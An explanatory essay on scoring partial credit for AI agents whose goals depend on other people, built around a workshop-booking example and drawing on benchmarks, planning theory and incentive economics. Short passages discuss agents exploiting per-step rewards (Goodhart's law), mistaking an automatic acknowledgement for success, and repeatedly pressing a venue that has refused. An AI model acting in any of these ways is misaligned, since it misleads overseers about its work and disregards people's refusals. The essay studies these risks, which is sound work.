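# Partial credit for AI agents when later steps depend on other people

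## Goals that need other people to act

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, filling in forms and sending messages. Many of the goals people give agents also need someone else to act, such as a supplier who has to answer, a manager who has to sign or customers who have to turn up. When an agent doesn't complete such a goal, whoever judges it must decide what the unfinished work was worth. Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for an incomplete goal, and it is hard to assign when the missing part was up to someone else.

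For example, an agent might have to arrange a workshop at an outside venue for a client who wants a particular date and at least 30 people in the room. The job has six steps, and each step after the first depends on the one before.

| Step | What has to happen | Who settles it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shortlist three suitable venues | The agent | Controlled |
| B | Send each venue a complete enquiry | The agent | Controlled |
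| C | A venue offers the date | The venue | Dependent |
| D | The client approves the quote | The client | Dependent |
| E | Send joining details to the participants | The agent | Controlled |
| F | At least 30 people attend | The participants | Dependent |

A controlled step is one that the agent can complete whatever other people do, once the prerequisites are in place. Step E, emailing the venue's address and a start time, is controlled, but the agent has no address to send until a venue and the client have both agreed. A dependent step is complete only if someone other than the agent, called the other party, acts or agrees. The other party may be a person, an organisation or a separate AI agent.

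Suppose two agents take on the job. The careful one picks three venues that suit the brief and sends each an enquiry with the date, headcount, room layout and budget. All three reply that they have nothing free on that date, and the run ends there. The careless one also shortlists three venues, but its enquiry leaves out the headcount, so it fails step B, which requires a complete enquiry. One venue offers the date anyway. The client approves the quote, the agent sends the joining details, and 34 people come.

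Only the careless agent's client got a workshop, and it would be odd to ignore that when assigning credit. But the careless agent also made the only mistake in either run, which did no harm because a venue happened to have a large enough room and was willing to quote without full details. Someone choosing an agent for next month's workshop might well prefer the careful one, though a single run of each is weak evidence.

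### Agents, benchmarks and checkpoints

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, reports that "agent" has no widely accepted definition. It builds on an earlier proposal with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses a broader definition that draws on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It covers any compound software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there. The broader definition is enough for partial credit, because the difficulty arises from agents' actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, says the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents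 directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In the workshop example, the client is both the user and the other party at step D, so the person who set the goal can also be the one who delays it.

People compare agents using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with measures of success that the designers choose in advance. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a benchmark stands in for a range of situations too wide to test in full. Each task has a grader, which is the logic that scores a run. The simplest grader gives a binary score, 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise.

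Binary scores are easy to reproduce and understand, but they discard a lot of information. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a human user a median of about 1.6 hours. It includes partial scores because pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and to one that finishes most of the work but misses a final check.

Evaluators usually give partial credit by setting checkpoints. Each checkpoint tests whether the agent reached a given stage of the goal and is worth a stated number of points. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with 175 tasks, each with its own checkpoints. One programming task has checkpoints for copying a code repository, building a program from it and starting a server. Other checkpoints test whether the agent's data are accurate, or whether it asked the right colleague for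 something. The colleagues are simulated users, which are language models that play the people an agent must deal with in a test.

An agent's score can differ a good deal between binary and partial scoring. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the best configuration, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If a completed task earns full marks, the agent earned an average of about 43% of the marks on the tasks it didn't complete.

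Xu and colleagues report a much smaller gap for their best performer, the now old Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. But under their scoring rule, an agent can earn only half the marks for a task until it passes every checkpoint. Without that rule, Gemini's partial score would be about 48%, so partial scores are comparable only when they are calculated under similar rules.

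Designers can score the same work in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, breaks each checkpoint into smaller tests and reports a binary success rate alongside three partial measures. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, one with two tests and the other with eight, and an agent passes both tests in the first and four of the eight in the second. Its binary score is 0, but its partial scores are 1/2 for the share of checkpoints passed in full, 3/4 for the average share of tests passed per checkpoint, and 6/10 for the share of all tests passed.

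Points can also carry weights. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long tasks for agents that work through a command line, scores each task as

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the score on subtask $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is the weight that the designers gave it. A task counts as resolved once $R$ reaches a set threshold. The formula is neutral between the two workshop runs, but the weights are not. Put all the weight on the shortlist and the enquiry, and the careful run comes out ahead; put it all on attendance, and the careless run does. Someone has to choose, and the choice says what they think the agent was for.

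### Dividing the goal

Giving partial credit requires dividing the task into stages. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend that each stage be defined by an acceptance condition, which is a state that someone can check, rather than by an arbitrary number of turns or tool calls. "Each of the three venues has received an enquiry that gives the date, headcount, layout and budget" is therefore a good stage, while "Spend twenty minutes contacting venues" is not a stage because it specifies only the time spent.

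Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build such tests, advises wording each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and making everything the grader checks clear in the task description. It would be unfair to fail the careless run for the missing headcount if the description never explained what a complete enquiry contains.

Peng and colleagues also separate how many stages a task has from how deep its longest chain runs. A hundred independent renames in a codebase are a lot of work with hardly any depth. A change to a database that then forces changes in storage, interface and client software has fewer stages, but each rests on the last. The workshop is of this second sort: six stages in a single chain, so that one refusal at step C finishes it. (The three enquiries inside step B don't depend on one another, which is exactly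 why it helps to send three.)

When a task requires several steps to all succeed, its binary score can be low even if each step usually succeeds. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs with probability 0.8 will complete all four only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time, even if the repairs get no harder. Their example concerns the agent's own errors, but the same arithmetic applies when other people cause the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent never makes a mistake on steps A, B and E, that some venue offers the date 60% of the time, that the client then approves 80% of the time, and that enough people come 70% of the time. The agent would complete the task about 34% of the time, so binary scoring would rate it at 34% even though it made no mistakes.

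It helps to split the dependent steps further into the agent's action, the other party's response, and the resulting state of the world.

| Step | The agent's act | The other party's response | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Enquiry sent | Venue replies | Venue offers the date |
| D | Quote sent to the client | Client replies | Client has approved the quote |
| F | Joining details sent | Participants accept or decline | At least 30 people are in the room |

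Steps C and F depend on acts by the agent that were already on the list, as steps B and E. The list left out the act that step D depends on, which is the agent passing the quote on to the client. If the client never approves because the quote never arrived, the failure is the agent's, even though D is a dependent step. A grader that looked only at the missing approval would blame the client.

The results in the columns can differ in other ways too. All three venues in the careful run responded, but none made an offer. An automatic acknowledgement is a response of sorts, but it has no bearing on the booking. People sometimes attend a workshop without having answered the invitation. The evidence for each column is also in a different place: the agent's outbox, its inbox, and somewhere outside the agent, such as a signed quote or a head count.

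Anthropic draws a similar distinction between the transcript of a run and its outcome. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. That distinction is enough for a flight because no other person has to decide anything. A venue booking depends on a person whose actions may never appear in the record, for instance if the manager telephones the client directly. When the record shows no reply from the venue, "unknown" is therefore a better verdict than "failed". *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) sensibly lets its judge abstain on an item when the saved record doesn't hold enough evidence to decide it.

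Existing tests of collaboration often check only the steps an agent can complete on its own. The checkpoints that Xu and colleagues class as collaboration include posting a message and asking for additional information, and an agent can do both regardless of how its colleague answers. The simulated user in *OSWORLD 2.0* has limited knowledge but answers when an agent asks for clarification, whereas a venue with no free rooms can't give the agent the booking it needs.

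One reason for this is how people build benchmarks. Anthropic wants every task to be passable by an agent that follows its instructions correctly, and *OSWORLD 2.0* removes tasks that remain infeasible after review. These are good rules for testing skill with software, but they also exclude cases like that of the careful agent, which followed its instructions correctly and got three refusals.

### What the score is for

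The two workshop runs are hard to rank partly because "credit" can mean several things. A score may measure an agent's capability or the value it delivered, or it may be used to train the agent's next version. There is no reason to expect one scoring rule to suit all three uses.

Someone interested in capability will look mostly at steps A, B and E, and at the act of passing on the quote. The careful run is good evidence on A and B but none on E, because the agent never had any joining details to send. Scoring E as zero would record a missing observation as a failure. In the careless run, the enquiry was faulty but the joining details were competent. Whether 34 people or 24 came on the day is weak evidence about the quality of either.

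When a score measures delivered value, the outcome matters more than how well the agent did its part. The client wanted a workshop, and a complete enquiry is worth nothing to them in itself. The careful run still has some value because, after three prompt refusals, the client knows to pick another date while there is still time. How much value depends on the client, and a fixed table of points will capture it badly.

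An agent's capability and its value to the user can differ even when no other party stands in the way. A guide from Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but the user would have been better off. The guide also describes trials that compare versions of an agent on real traffic, which are slow but directly measure outcomes for users.

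Peng and colleagues make a related distinction between deployment benchmarks, which test whether a complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, and diagnostic benchmarks, which are meant to explain why it behaves as it does. They hold that neither replaces the other, and complain that people often treat deployment results as diagnoses. The careless run would be easy to misread this way. Its success shows that the whole arrangement worked once, but someone who looked only at the attendance figure could conclude that the agent writes good enquiries.

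Scoring matters more in training because the score changes how the agent behaves later. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. When the only reward comes at the end of a long run, it is hard to tell which of several hundred actions deserved it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives this as a reason for intermediate rewards, which provide feedback before the run ends.

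If attendance alone earns reward, the careless run reinforces everything the agent did, including leaving out the headcount, while the careful run reinforces nothing. The agent may still learn to send complete enquiries. If these do win more offers, they will earn more reward on average, because good luck is as likely in a careful run as in a careless one. But the difference may only become clear after a great many workshops.

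Awarding points for each stage would help the agent learn sooner, but the agent could also learn to exploit them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes open to exploitation once people optimise for it. An agent that earns most of its points at step B could learn to write polished enquiries to venues that are unlikely to say yes.

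## Planning theory: what an agent can guarantee and when it should stop

The workshop table divides its steps into controlled and dependent by common sense. Planning theory, the part of AI research that studies how to choose actions before taking them, has a stricter test. A planning problem lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the states each action may lead to. When an action may lead to several states, the agent doesn't control which one follows. For instance, after the agent sends an enquiry, waiting a day may lead to an offer, a refusal or more silence. A plan specifies an action for every state the agent might reach, so it can include instructions such as "if this venue refuses, write to the next one".

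### Strong, weak and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes plans by how much they guarantee. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever outcomes occur. A weak plan has some chance of reaching it, meaning that at least one path through the plan ends at the goal (Nau, *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*). A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may loop, but it can always still finish, and if it finishes, it has reached the goal.

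The workshop as a whole has only weak plans, because the agent cannot prevent a venue from refusing. Shortlisting three venues has a strong plan if three suitable venues exist. So a controlled step is one that has a strong plan once its prerequisites are in place, and a dependent step is one that has no strong plan even then.

That definition is slightly too strict. Enquiry forms time out and mail servers reject messages, so even step B, sending the enquiries, has no strong plan. It does have a strong cyclic plan, which is to submit the form, check whether it went through, and resubmit it if it didn't. Most people would still call that step controlled, and rightly, as long as retrying eventually works.

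Planning researchers call this assumption fairness. Camacho and McIlraith, in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, adapt a definition from Cimatti and colleagues. A run is unfair if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often but one of its possible outcomes occurs only finitely many times. A strong cyclic plan reaches the goal in every fair run. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, state the assumption in terms of probability. If every outcome has a probability above zero, a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal almost certainly, although there is no upper limit on how long it may take.

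An unreliable website fits this well. If each attempt to submit a form has a 30% chance of failing, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance that five attempts all fail is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%.

Fairness is a claim about repeating an action in the same state, but a venue manager who has already refused once is in a different state from before. The chance that she agrees may now be zero, or it may shrink with each further request. Suppose the first repeat has a 10% chance of changing her mind, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, halving each time. Every request has some chance of success, but an agent that asked forever would still succeed only about 19% of the time.

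A list of possible outcomes doesn't show whether repeating an action will eventually work. De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina (2010), in *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, illustrate this with two slot machines. One is mechanical and pays out now and then. The other is electronic and may have a bug that makes it lose forever. Both have the same description in the planning problem, since playing either leads to a win or a loss, but only the mechanical one is sure to pay out if someone keeps playing. The three authors therefore ask the person who writes the problem to state which outcomes must recur when an action is repeated. Camacho and McIlraith similarly label each outcome according to whether a plan may count on it. They contrast a lift button, which does bring the lift if someone keeps pressing it, with a lottery, in which no particular number ever has to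 come up. In the workshop example, "the form goes through" would be labelled as an outcome the plan may count on, and "the manager changes her mind" as one it may not.

Labels also help identify plans that succeed for a bad reason. In an example from Camacho and McIlraith, a robot has to move a block from the top of another block to the table, and its gripper sometimes drops things. In one strong cyclic plan, the robot keeps picking the block up and putting it back until the gripper happens to drop it on the table. The plan meets the formal definition, but it succeeds only because of a fault. Similarly, an agent could keep resending its enquiry until a receptionist booked the room by mistake, and a grader that checked only the booking would give it full marks.

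### Doing one's best without a guarantee

If the workshop has no strong plan, a planner that looks only for guarantees will report that there is no solution, which doesn't help a client who would still like the agent to try. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) defines what it means to try properly when nobody knows how likely each outcome is.

In their terms, strategy 1 dominates strategy 2 if it achieves the goal against every behaviour of the environment that strategy 2 succeeds against. It strictly dominates if it also succeeds against at least one behaviour where strategy 2 fails. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. The environment includes everyone except the agent, so in the workshop it covers the venues, the client and the participants.

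Take the two enquiries from the workshop runs, and suppose that venues come in the following types.

| Enquiry | Venue that will quote for any enquiry | Venue that quotes only for complete enquiries | Venue that refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Offer | Offer | No offer |
| Headcount missing | Offer | No offer | No offer |

The complete enquiry strictly dominates the incomplete one, so the two agents can be ranked at step B without looking at their outcomes. The careful agent made the better choice given what either could have known beforehand, even though the venues it contacted refused and the careless agent happened to contact one that would quote for anything.

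The comparison depends on which venues we consider possible. If some venue would make an offer only to people who leave out the headcount, neither enquiry dominates the other. Aminof and colleagues handle such cases by letting the designer state assumptions about the environment, and a designer could reasonably assume that no such venue exists. But someone has to defend that assumption, because it affects how the enquiries rank, as the weights in a scoring formula would.

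Best-effort strategies always exist, and when success can be guaranteed, they are exactly the strategies that guarantee it. Finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than finding one that guarantees success, though both can take time doubly exponential in the length of the problem's description. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) adapts the general method to planning problems and reports that the adapted version performs much better. Booking a room doesn't require such an algorithm, but the definition is a good standard for judging a run.

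Each moment of a run is winning if the agent can now guarantee the goal, losing if nothing can achieve it, and pending if the outcome depends on what others do. A best-effort strategy never turns a pending moment into a losing one if it can avoid doing so. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) states that such a strategy will also enforce any goal that the environment's cooperation makes enforceable. Once a venue has offered the date and the client has approved, sending the joining details is up to the agent, so failing to send them can't count as a best effort.

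By the same test, the careful agent may have stopped too early. After three refusals, the moment was losing only if the agent was restricted to three venues. If its instructions let it look for a fourth, the moment was still pending when it stopped, and an agent that kept looking would have dominated it. The careful agent therefore deserves full marks for effort only if its instructions limited it to three venues.

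The definition has two gaps as a guide to behaviour. The first is that it ignores probability. Suppose the agent has time to ask only one of two venues, one that usually has rooms and one that almost never does. Because it is possible that only the second has a room, neither choice dominates the other, and both count as best efforts.

Best effort also leaves out cost, which matters more for stopping. An agent that gives up on a silent venue after a week succeeds in fewer possible cases than one that keeps waiting, because the venue might reply on day eight. Waiting therefore strictly dominates giving up until the morning of the workshop, and an agent that takes best effort literally would never stop while it had any chance of success.

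### When to drop a goal

Philosophers and AI researchers studied when an agent should stop long before agents could send email. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. They meant their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. "Belief" and "goal" are terms in their formal model, and using them for a program implies nothing about its inner life.

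Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the central definition in a slightly altered form. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is currently false, wants $p$ to become true, and keeps wanting this until one of three things happens:

$$\text{UNTIL}\,[\,\text{BEL}\,p \;\lor\; \text{BEL}\,\Box\neg p \;\lor\; \text{BEL}\,\neg q\,]\quad \text{GOAL}\,\Diamond p$$

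Here $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will be true at some point, and $\Box\neg p$ means that it never will be. The agent keeps the goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that $q$, the reason for having the goal, no longer holds. For the agent trying to secure an offer from a venue, $p$ is "a venue has offered the date" and $q$ might be "the client still wants the workshop".

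*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three kinds of commitment, which differ in when an agent may drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff don't let an agent hold a goal it believes is unachievable, so an open-minded agent also drops intentions it believes it can't achieve.

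| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No venue in the city has a room on that date | Keeps asking | Stops | Stops |
| The client has cancelled the workshop | Keeps asking | Keeps asking | Stops |
| A venue has been silent for ten days | Keeps waiting | Keeps waiting | Keeps waiting |

The middle row assumes that the open-minded agent drops the goal when the client does, and someone has to build in that behavior. A single-minded agent would still book a room for a workshop that nobody wanted anymore, which seems a good reason to prefer open-minded commitment for any agent acting on someone else's behalf.

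Blind commitment can also lead an agent to believe wrongly that it has succeeded. The agent may drop an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no intention lasts forever, since an agent shouldn't put things off indefinitely, and prove that the agent must therefore eventually believe it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they have to assume its beliefs are correct, which they admit is hard for real agents to live up to. An agent under pressure to finish, with no permitted way to report failure, might well mistake a venue's automatic acknowledgement for an offer. The theorem concerns an idealised agent and doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it's a good argument for letting every agent stop and report failure.

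Rao and Georgeff also consider mixtures, such as an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This seems backwards for the workshop, because a particular venue is only a means and the agent should give it up sooner than the workshop.

An agent that stops pursuing a shared goal should also tell its partner why. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with a convoy of two cars, in which A leads the way until B knows how to get home. If each driver intends only to do their own part, A may drive off on realising that he doesn't know the way, leaving B puzzled. A joint commitment prevents this. Under it, a member who privately discovers that the shared goal has been achieved or is impossible drops that goal but takes on a new one, which is to let the other know.

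In the workshop example, the agent and the client have a joint commitment. The agent must report to the client after three refusals, and the client must tell the agent if they cancel. The prompt refusals in the careful run helped the client only if the agent passed them on, so the report should have been on the list of steps. The agent controls that step, and adding it makes a guarantee possible where there was none before. There is no strong plan for getting a venue to offer the date by Friday, but there is a plan, as reliable as the agent's email, for giving the client either an offer or an explanation of why there isn't one by then.

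The venue, by contrast, hasn't agreed to anything, so it has no duty to reply, even to say that it isn't interested. Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that team members can always reach one another, which isn't true when someone doesn't reply. They suggest in a footnote that the condition $q$ can serve as an escape clause for such cases, for example by including an expiry date after which the commitment lapses even if nobody knows whether the goal is achievable.

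The case in the bottom row of the table needs an expiry date. Without one, none of the three kinds of agent has grounds to stop, because ten days of silence don't prove that an offer is impossible. The theories don't cover how to choose the date.

### How long to wait for a silent venue

Suppose that 60% of venues ever reply to an enquiry, and that half of the remaining replies arrive in each two-day period. (These numbers and the sums of money below are invented.) Out of 100 venues, 30 have replied after two days. Of the 70 still silent, 30 will reply later and 40 never will, so the chance that a silent venue will still reply is 30/70, or 0.43. This chance falls to 15/55, or 0.27, after four days and to 7.5/47.5, or 0.16, after six.

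This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. The hypothesis is that the venue is one that replies, and the evidence is $t$ days of silence. A venue that replies has a probability of $2^{-t/2}$ of still being silent after $t$ days, while a venue that never replies is certain to be silent. So

$$p_t = \frac{0.6 \times 2^{-t/2}}{0.6 \times 2^{-t/2} + 0.4}$$

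This is quicker to work out in one's head using odds. The odds that the venue will reply start at 3 to 2 and halve every two days.

To turn this into a stopping rule, the agent needs to know what a reply is worth and what waiting costs. Suppose an offer of the date is worth £400 more to the client than the fallback of choosing another date, and that half of all replies are offers. A reply is then worth £200 on average. Suppose also that each two days of delay cost the client £20, because rooms on other dates are filling up. The chance of a reply in the next two days is half of $p_t$, so the agent should wait another two days if

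$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_t \times £200 > £20$$

| Days of silence | Chance of any reply | Chance of a reply in the next two days | Expected gain from waiting two more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | £60 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.21 | £43 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.14 | £27 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.08 | £16 |

The agent should wait on day 4 and stop on day 6. It doesn't need to look more than two days ahead, because the gain from waiting only falls as the silence goes on. Once that gain drops below £20, it stays below £20.

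If the venue replies on day 1 that it has nothing free, the agent should stop waiting immediately, because no offer is coming. That refusal is better for the client than silence, since if the venue never replies, the delay costs £60 before the agent gives up.

The agent should also wait less if a second venue has already offered the date. Say that offer is worth £300 to the client and will stay open. An offer from the silent venue would now add only £100, so a reply, which could be a refusal, is worth £50 on average. Even on the day of the enquiry, waiting two days would bring an expected gain of only £15, so the agent should accept the second venue's offer.

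A second venue that has not replied has the opposite effect, because the agent can wait for both at once. In the workshop the agent wrote to three venues. If all three have been silent for six days, the chance that at least one makes an offer in the next two days is about 11%, which is worth £46. If they stay silent, the chance of an offer in the following two days is worth £25 on day 8 and £13 on day 10, so the agent should stop on day 10 instead of day 6. This assumes that the venues are silent for unrelated reasons. If the agent's messages all went to spam folders, waiting for three venues is little better than waiting for one, and it would be sensible to telephone.

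The answer also depends on the share of venues that ever reply. If that share were 90%, the same rule would have the agent wait for a single silent venue until day 12. If it were 100%, a reply would remain certain however long the venue had been silent, and waiting two more days would always be worth £100. This is the fairness assumption expressed as a reply rate. An agent that treats a venue like a flaky website in effect makes that assumption, so it never has a reason to stop. To set a defensible expiry date, a designer needs records of how often and how quickly venues reply.

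About one in six venues that have been silent for six days will eventually reply, so an agent that correctly stops on day 6 will sometimes seem to have stopped too soon when a reply arrives on day 7. Marking it down for this would penalise a good decision for its outcome. It would be fairer to ask whether the agent stopped at a sensible time given what it knew, and whether it told the client it had stopped.

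### What the rule leaves out

The £20 in the stopping rule is the client's cost, and the calculation leaves out the burden on the person at the venue who has to read the messages. This omission does little harm while the agent is only waiting, but it matters once the agent can send reminders. Suppose a reminder raises the chance of a reply by five percentage points. It is then worth £10 to the client and takes the agent almost no effort to send. By the same calculation, the next one is also worth sending if it helps at all. A human assistant stops after two or three because writing them is tedious and a fourth would be embarrassing, but software has no such restraint unless someone builds it in.

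One could put a price on the venue's time. If reading and answering a reminder takes someone five minutes, valued at £2, then a reminder worth £10 passes the test and one worth £1 doesn't. This is better than ignoring the burden, and it would stop most agents fairly soon. But the price has to reflect what other agents are doing, which an agent can't see from its own outbox. If two hundred agents each send one polite reminder, they can take up a receptionist's whole week.

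Putting a price on asking again is also the wrong way to handle a refusal. If asking again only costs £2, a client with enough at stake will always find it worth paying, and the venue's refusal becomes just the start of a negotiation. People generally think a refusal has more force than that. The venue's manager is entitled to turn the booking down and have the agent stop asking, without having to show that her reasons outweigh the client's.

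Planning theory has no natural place for that entitlement, because it treats the other party as part of the environment. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* recommends that an agent with no guaranteed plan should "try its best to pursue the goal by exploiting human reactions". "Exploiting" is presumably meant in a technical sense, but a best-effort agent that thinks a manager might change her mind is in a pending moment, and by definition must keep open some route to a yes. If asking again is the only route, it must ask again. Labelling her change of mind as something the plan can't count on doesn't prevent this, because the label limits what the agent may rely on, not what it may do.

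Writing the restriction into the goal fails in the case it was meant for, when the only suitable venue refuses. Aminof and colleagues allow a goal that requires the agent to get the booking and never repeat a request after a refusal. But once the venue has refused, the agent can't get the booking without asking again, so it fails the combined goal whatever it does. When a goal can no longer be achieved, every strategy counts as a best effort, including one that sends the manager forty more emails.

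The restriction therefore has to limit the agent's available actions rather than form part of its goal. After a clear refusal, the agent may not repeat the request to that person, however much the client stands to gain. The designer still has to decide what counts as repeating it. If a manager replies "We're full on the 12th", the agent can still ask about the 19th if the client would accept that date. If the reply is "Please stop writing to us", the agent can't ask about another date or try the manager's colleague.

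## Incentive theory: whether to credit results that others decide

Long before AI agents existed, firms had to decide whether to judge people by results they don't fully control. Under the controllability principle in accounting, people answer only for what they can influence. Economists use the informativeness principle, which counts any result that is evidence about what the person did. The two principles seem to conflict over whether to credit an agent for a venue's offer, because the venue decides whether to make the offer but a good enquiry makes it more likely.

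*Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes an earlier statement of the controllability principle, that firms should evaluate people only on the factors they control. Under a strict reading, the workshop agent earns credit only for its own acts. Accountants usually read the principle more loosely, to cover the outcomes people affect. The agent would then also earn credit for the offer, the approval and the attendance, because it affects all three.

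It is also hard to say where control ends. Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026), in *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, studied the redesign of a performance measurement system around the controllability principle. *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, a Stockholm School of Economics summary of their work with Swedish municipalities, reports that the boundary kept shifting. The boundary is also hard to draw for an agent arranging a workshop, which can't make a full venue offer a room but chooses which venues to ask and how early to write.

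Economists approached the question through contracts. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considers an employer who can see the payoff from an employee's work but not how hard the employee works. He concludes that a further signal allows a better contract whenever it provides information about the employee's action that the payoff doesn't. Such a signal has some value even if it is very noisy or the employee doesn't control it. Antle and Demski examined the conflict between this result and the accountants' rule in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988).

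### What an offer reveals about the enquiry

Suppose a good enquiry gets an offer with probability 0.5 and a poor one with probability 0.2. (All the workshop numbers here are invented.) An offer is 2.5 times as likely after a good enquiry as after a poor one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the enquiry was good by 2.5. If no offer comes, the odds are multiplied by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If half of all enquiries are good, the chance that an enquiry was good rises to 71% after an offer and falls to 38% without one.

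These multipliers are likelihood ratios. As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the informativeness principle, a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. By that test, the offer should count even though the venue decides.

A score that ignores venues' offers discards evidence about the quality of the agent's enquiries. One answer is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many runs. Suppose an agent's enquiries are either all good or all poor. If 10 of 20 unrelated venues make an offer, the odds that the enquiries are good rise by a factor of about 87. If only 4 do, the odds fall by a factor of about 47.

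For the two workshop runs, however, this calculation ranks the careless agent above the careful one, even though the careful agent wrote the complete enquiry. Three refusals multiply the careful agent's odds by $0.625^3$, or 0.24. If the careless agent got one offer and two refusals, its odds barely change, since $2.5 \times 0.625^2 \approx 0.98$.

"No offer" doesn't distinguish venues that are full from venues that couldn't understand the enquiry. Suppose 40% of venues are full regardless of what the enquiry says, and that silence and requests for missing details count as "no clear answer".

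| | Offer | "We're full" | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a good enquiry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After a poor enquiry | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect on the odds that the enquiry was good | × 2.5 | × 1 | × 0.25 |

All three venues told the careful agent that they had nothing free, so their refusals don't change its odds. A grader that records why a venue refused is therefore much fairer than one that records only the refusal. But the grader has to trust the stated reason, and a polite manager may also write "we're full" when an enquiry has annoyed her.

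Holmström gives a similar example, in which a repairman looks after a machine that can also break down because of a component he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. Knowing about that fault helps the employer judge how well he did his own work.

That partly reconciles the two principles. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström argues that the controllability principle, properly interpreted, means paying people on the most informative measure available. That measure can include other people's results, because they help filter out shared bad luck. For example, if every agent that asked about the 12th was refused, another refusal for that date isn't evidence that the agent who received it did poor work.

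Holmström's theorem is about pay, and some of it doesn't apply to AI agents. His employee dislikes both effort and risk, and the extra signal lets the employer give the same incentive while exposing the employee to less risk. An agent in training earns no wage, and luck in its rewards mainly slows its learning. The statistical part of the theorem applies better. Holmström remarks that the best contract looks as if the employer were inferring how hard the employee worked, although in the model she already knows. Someone grading an unfamiliar agent doesn't already know, and the purpose of grading is to make that inference.

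### When the grader can read the enquiry

A grader with the enquiry in front of it may not need the venue's answer at all. Write $a$ for how well the agent worked, $x$ for the enquiry and $y$ for the answer. Holmström's condition for $y$ to add nothing is that their joint probability splits into two factors,

$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\,h(x, a)$$

so that $a$ appears only in the factor without $y$. Statisticians then call $x$ a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about $a$ that the pair contains. (In Holmström's paper $x$ is the payoff, but the algebra doesn't depend on that.)

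The condition holds if the agent's work reaches the venue only through the enquiry. Then $h$ is the probability that an agent working to a given standard writes this enquiry, and $g$ is the probability that a venue answers this enquiry as it did. Given the enquiry's text, an offer is equally likely whether a careful or a careless agent wrote the enquiry, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A grader who can see that the careless agent left out the headcount learns nothing more about the agent's work from the venue's offer.

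Holmström finds the same structure in insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. Under the best policy, the householder pays a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer covers the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further evidence about the precautions. Similarly, an agent that has earned its marks for a complete enquiry shouldn't get more just because the venue offered a nicer room.

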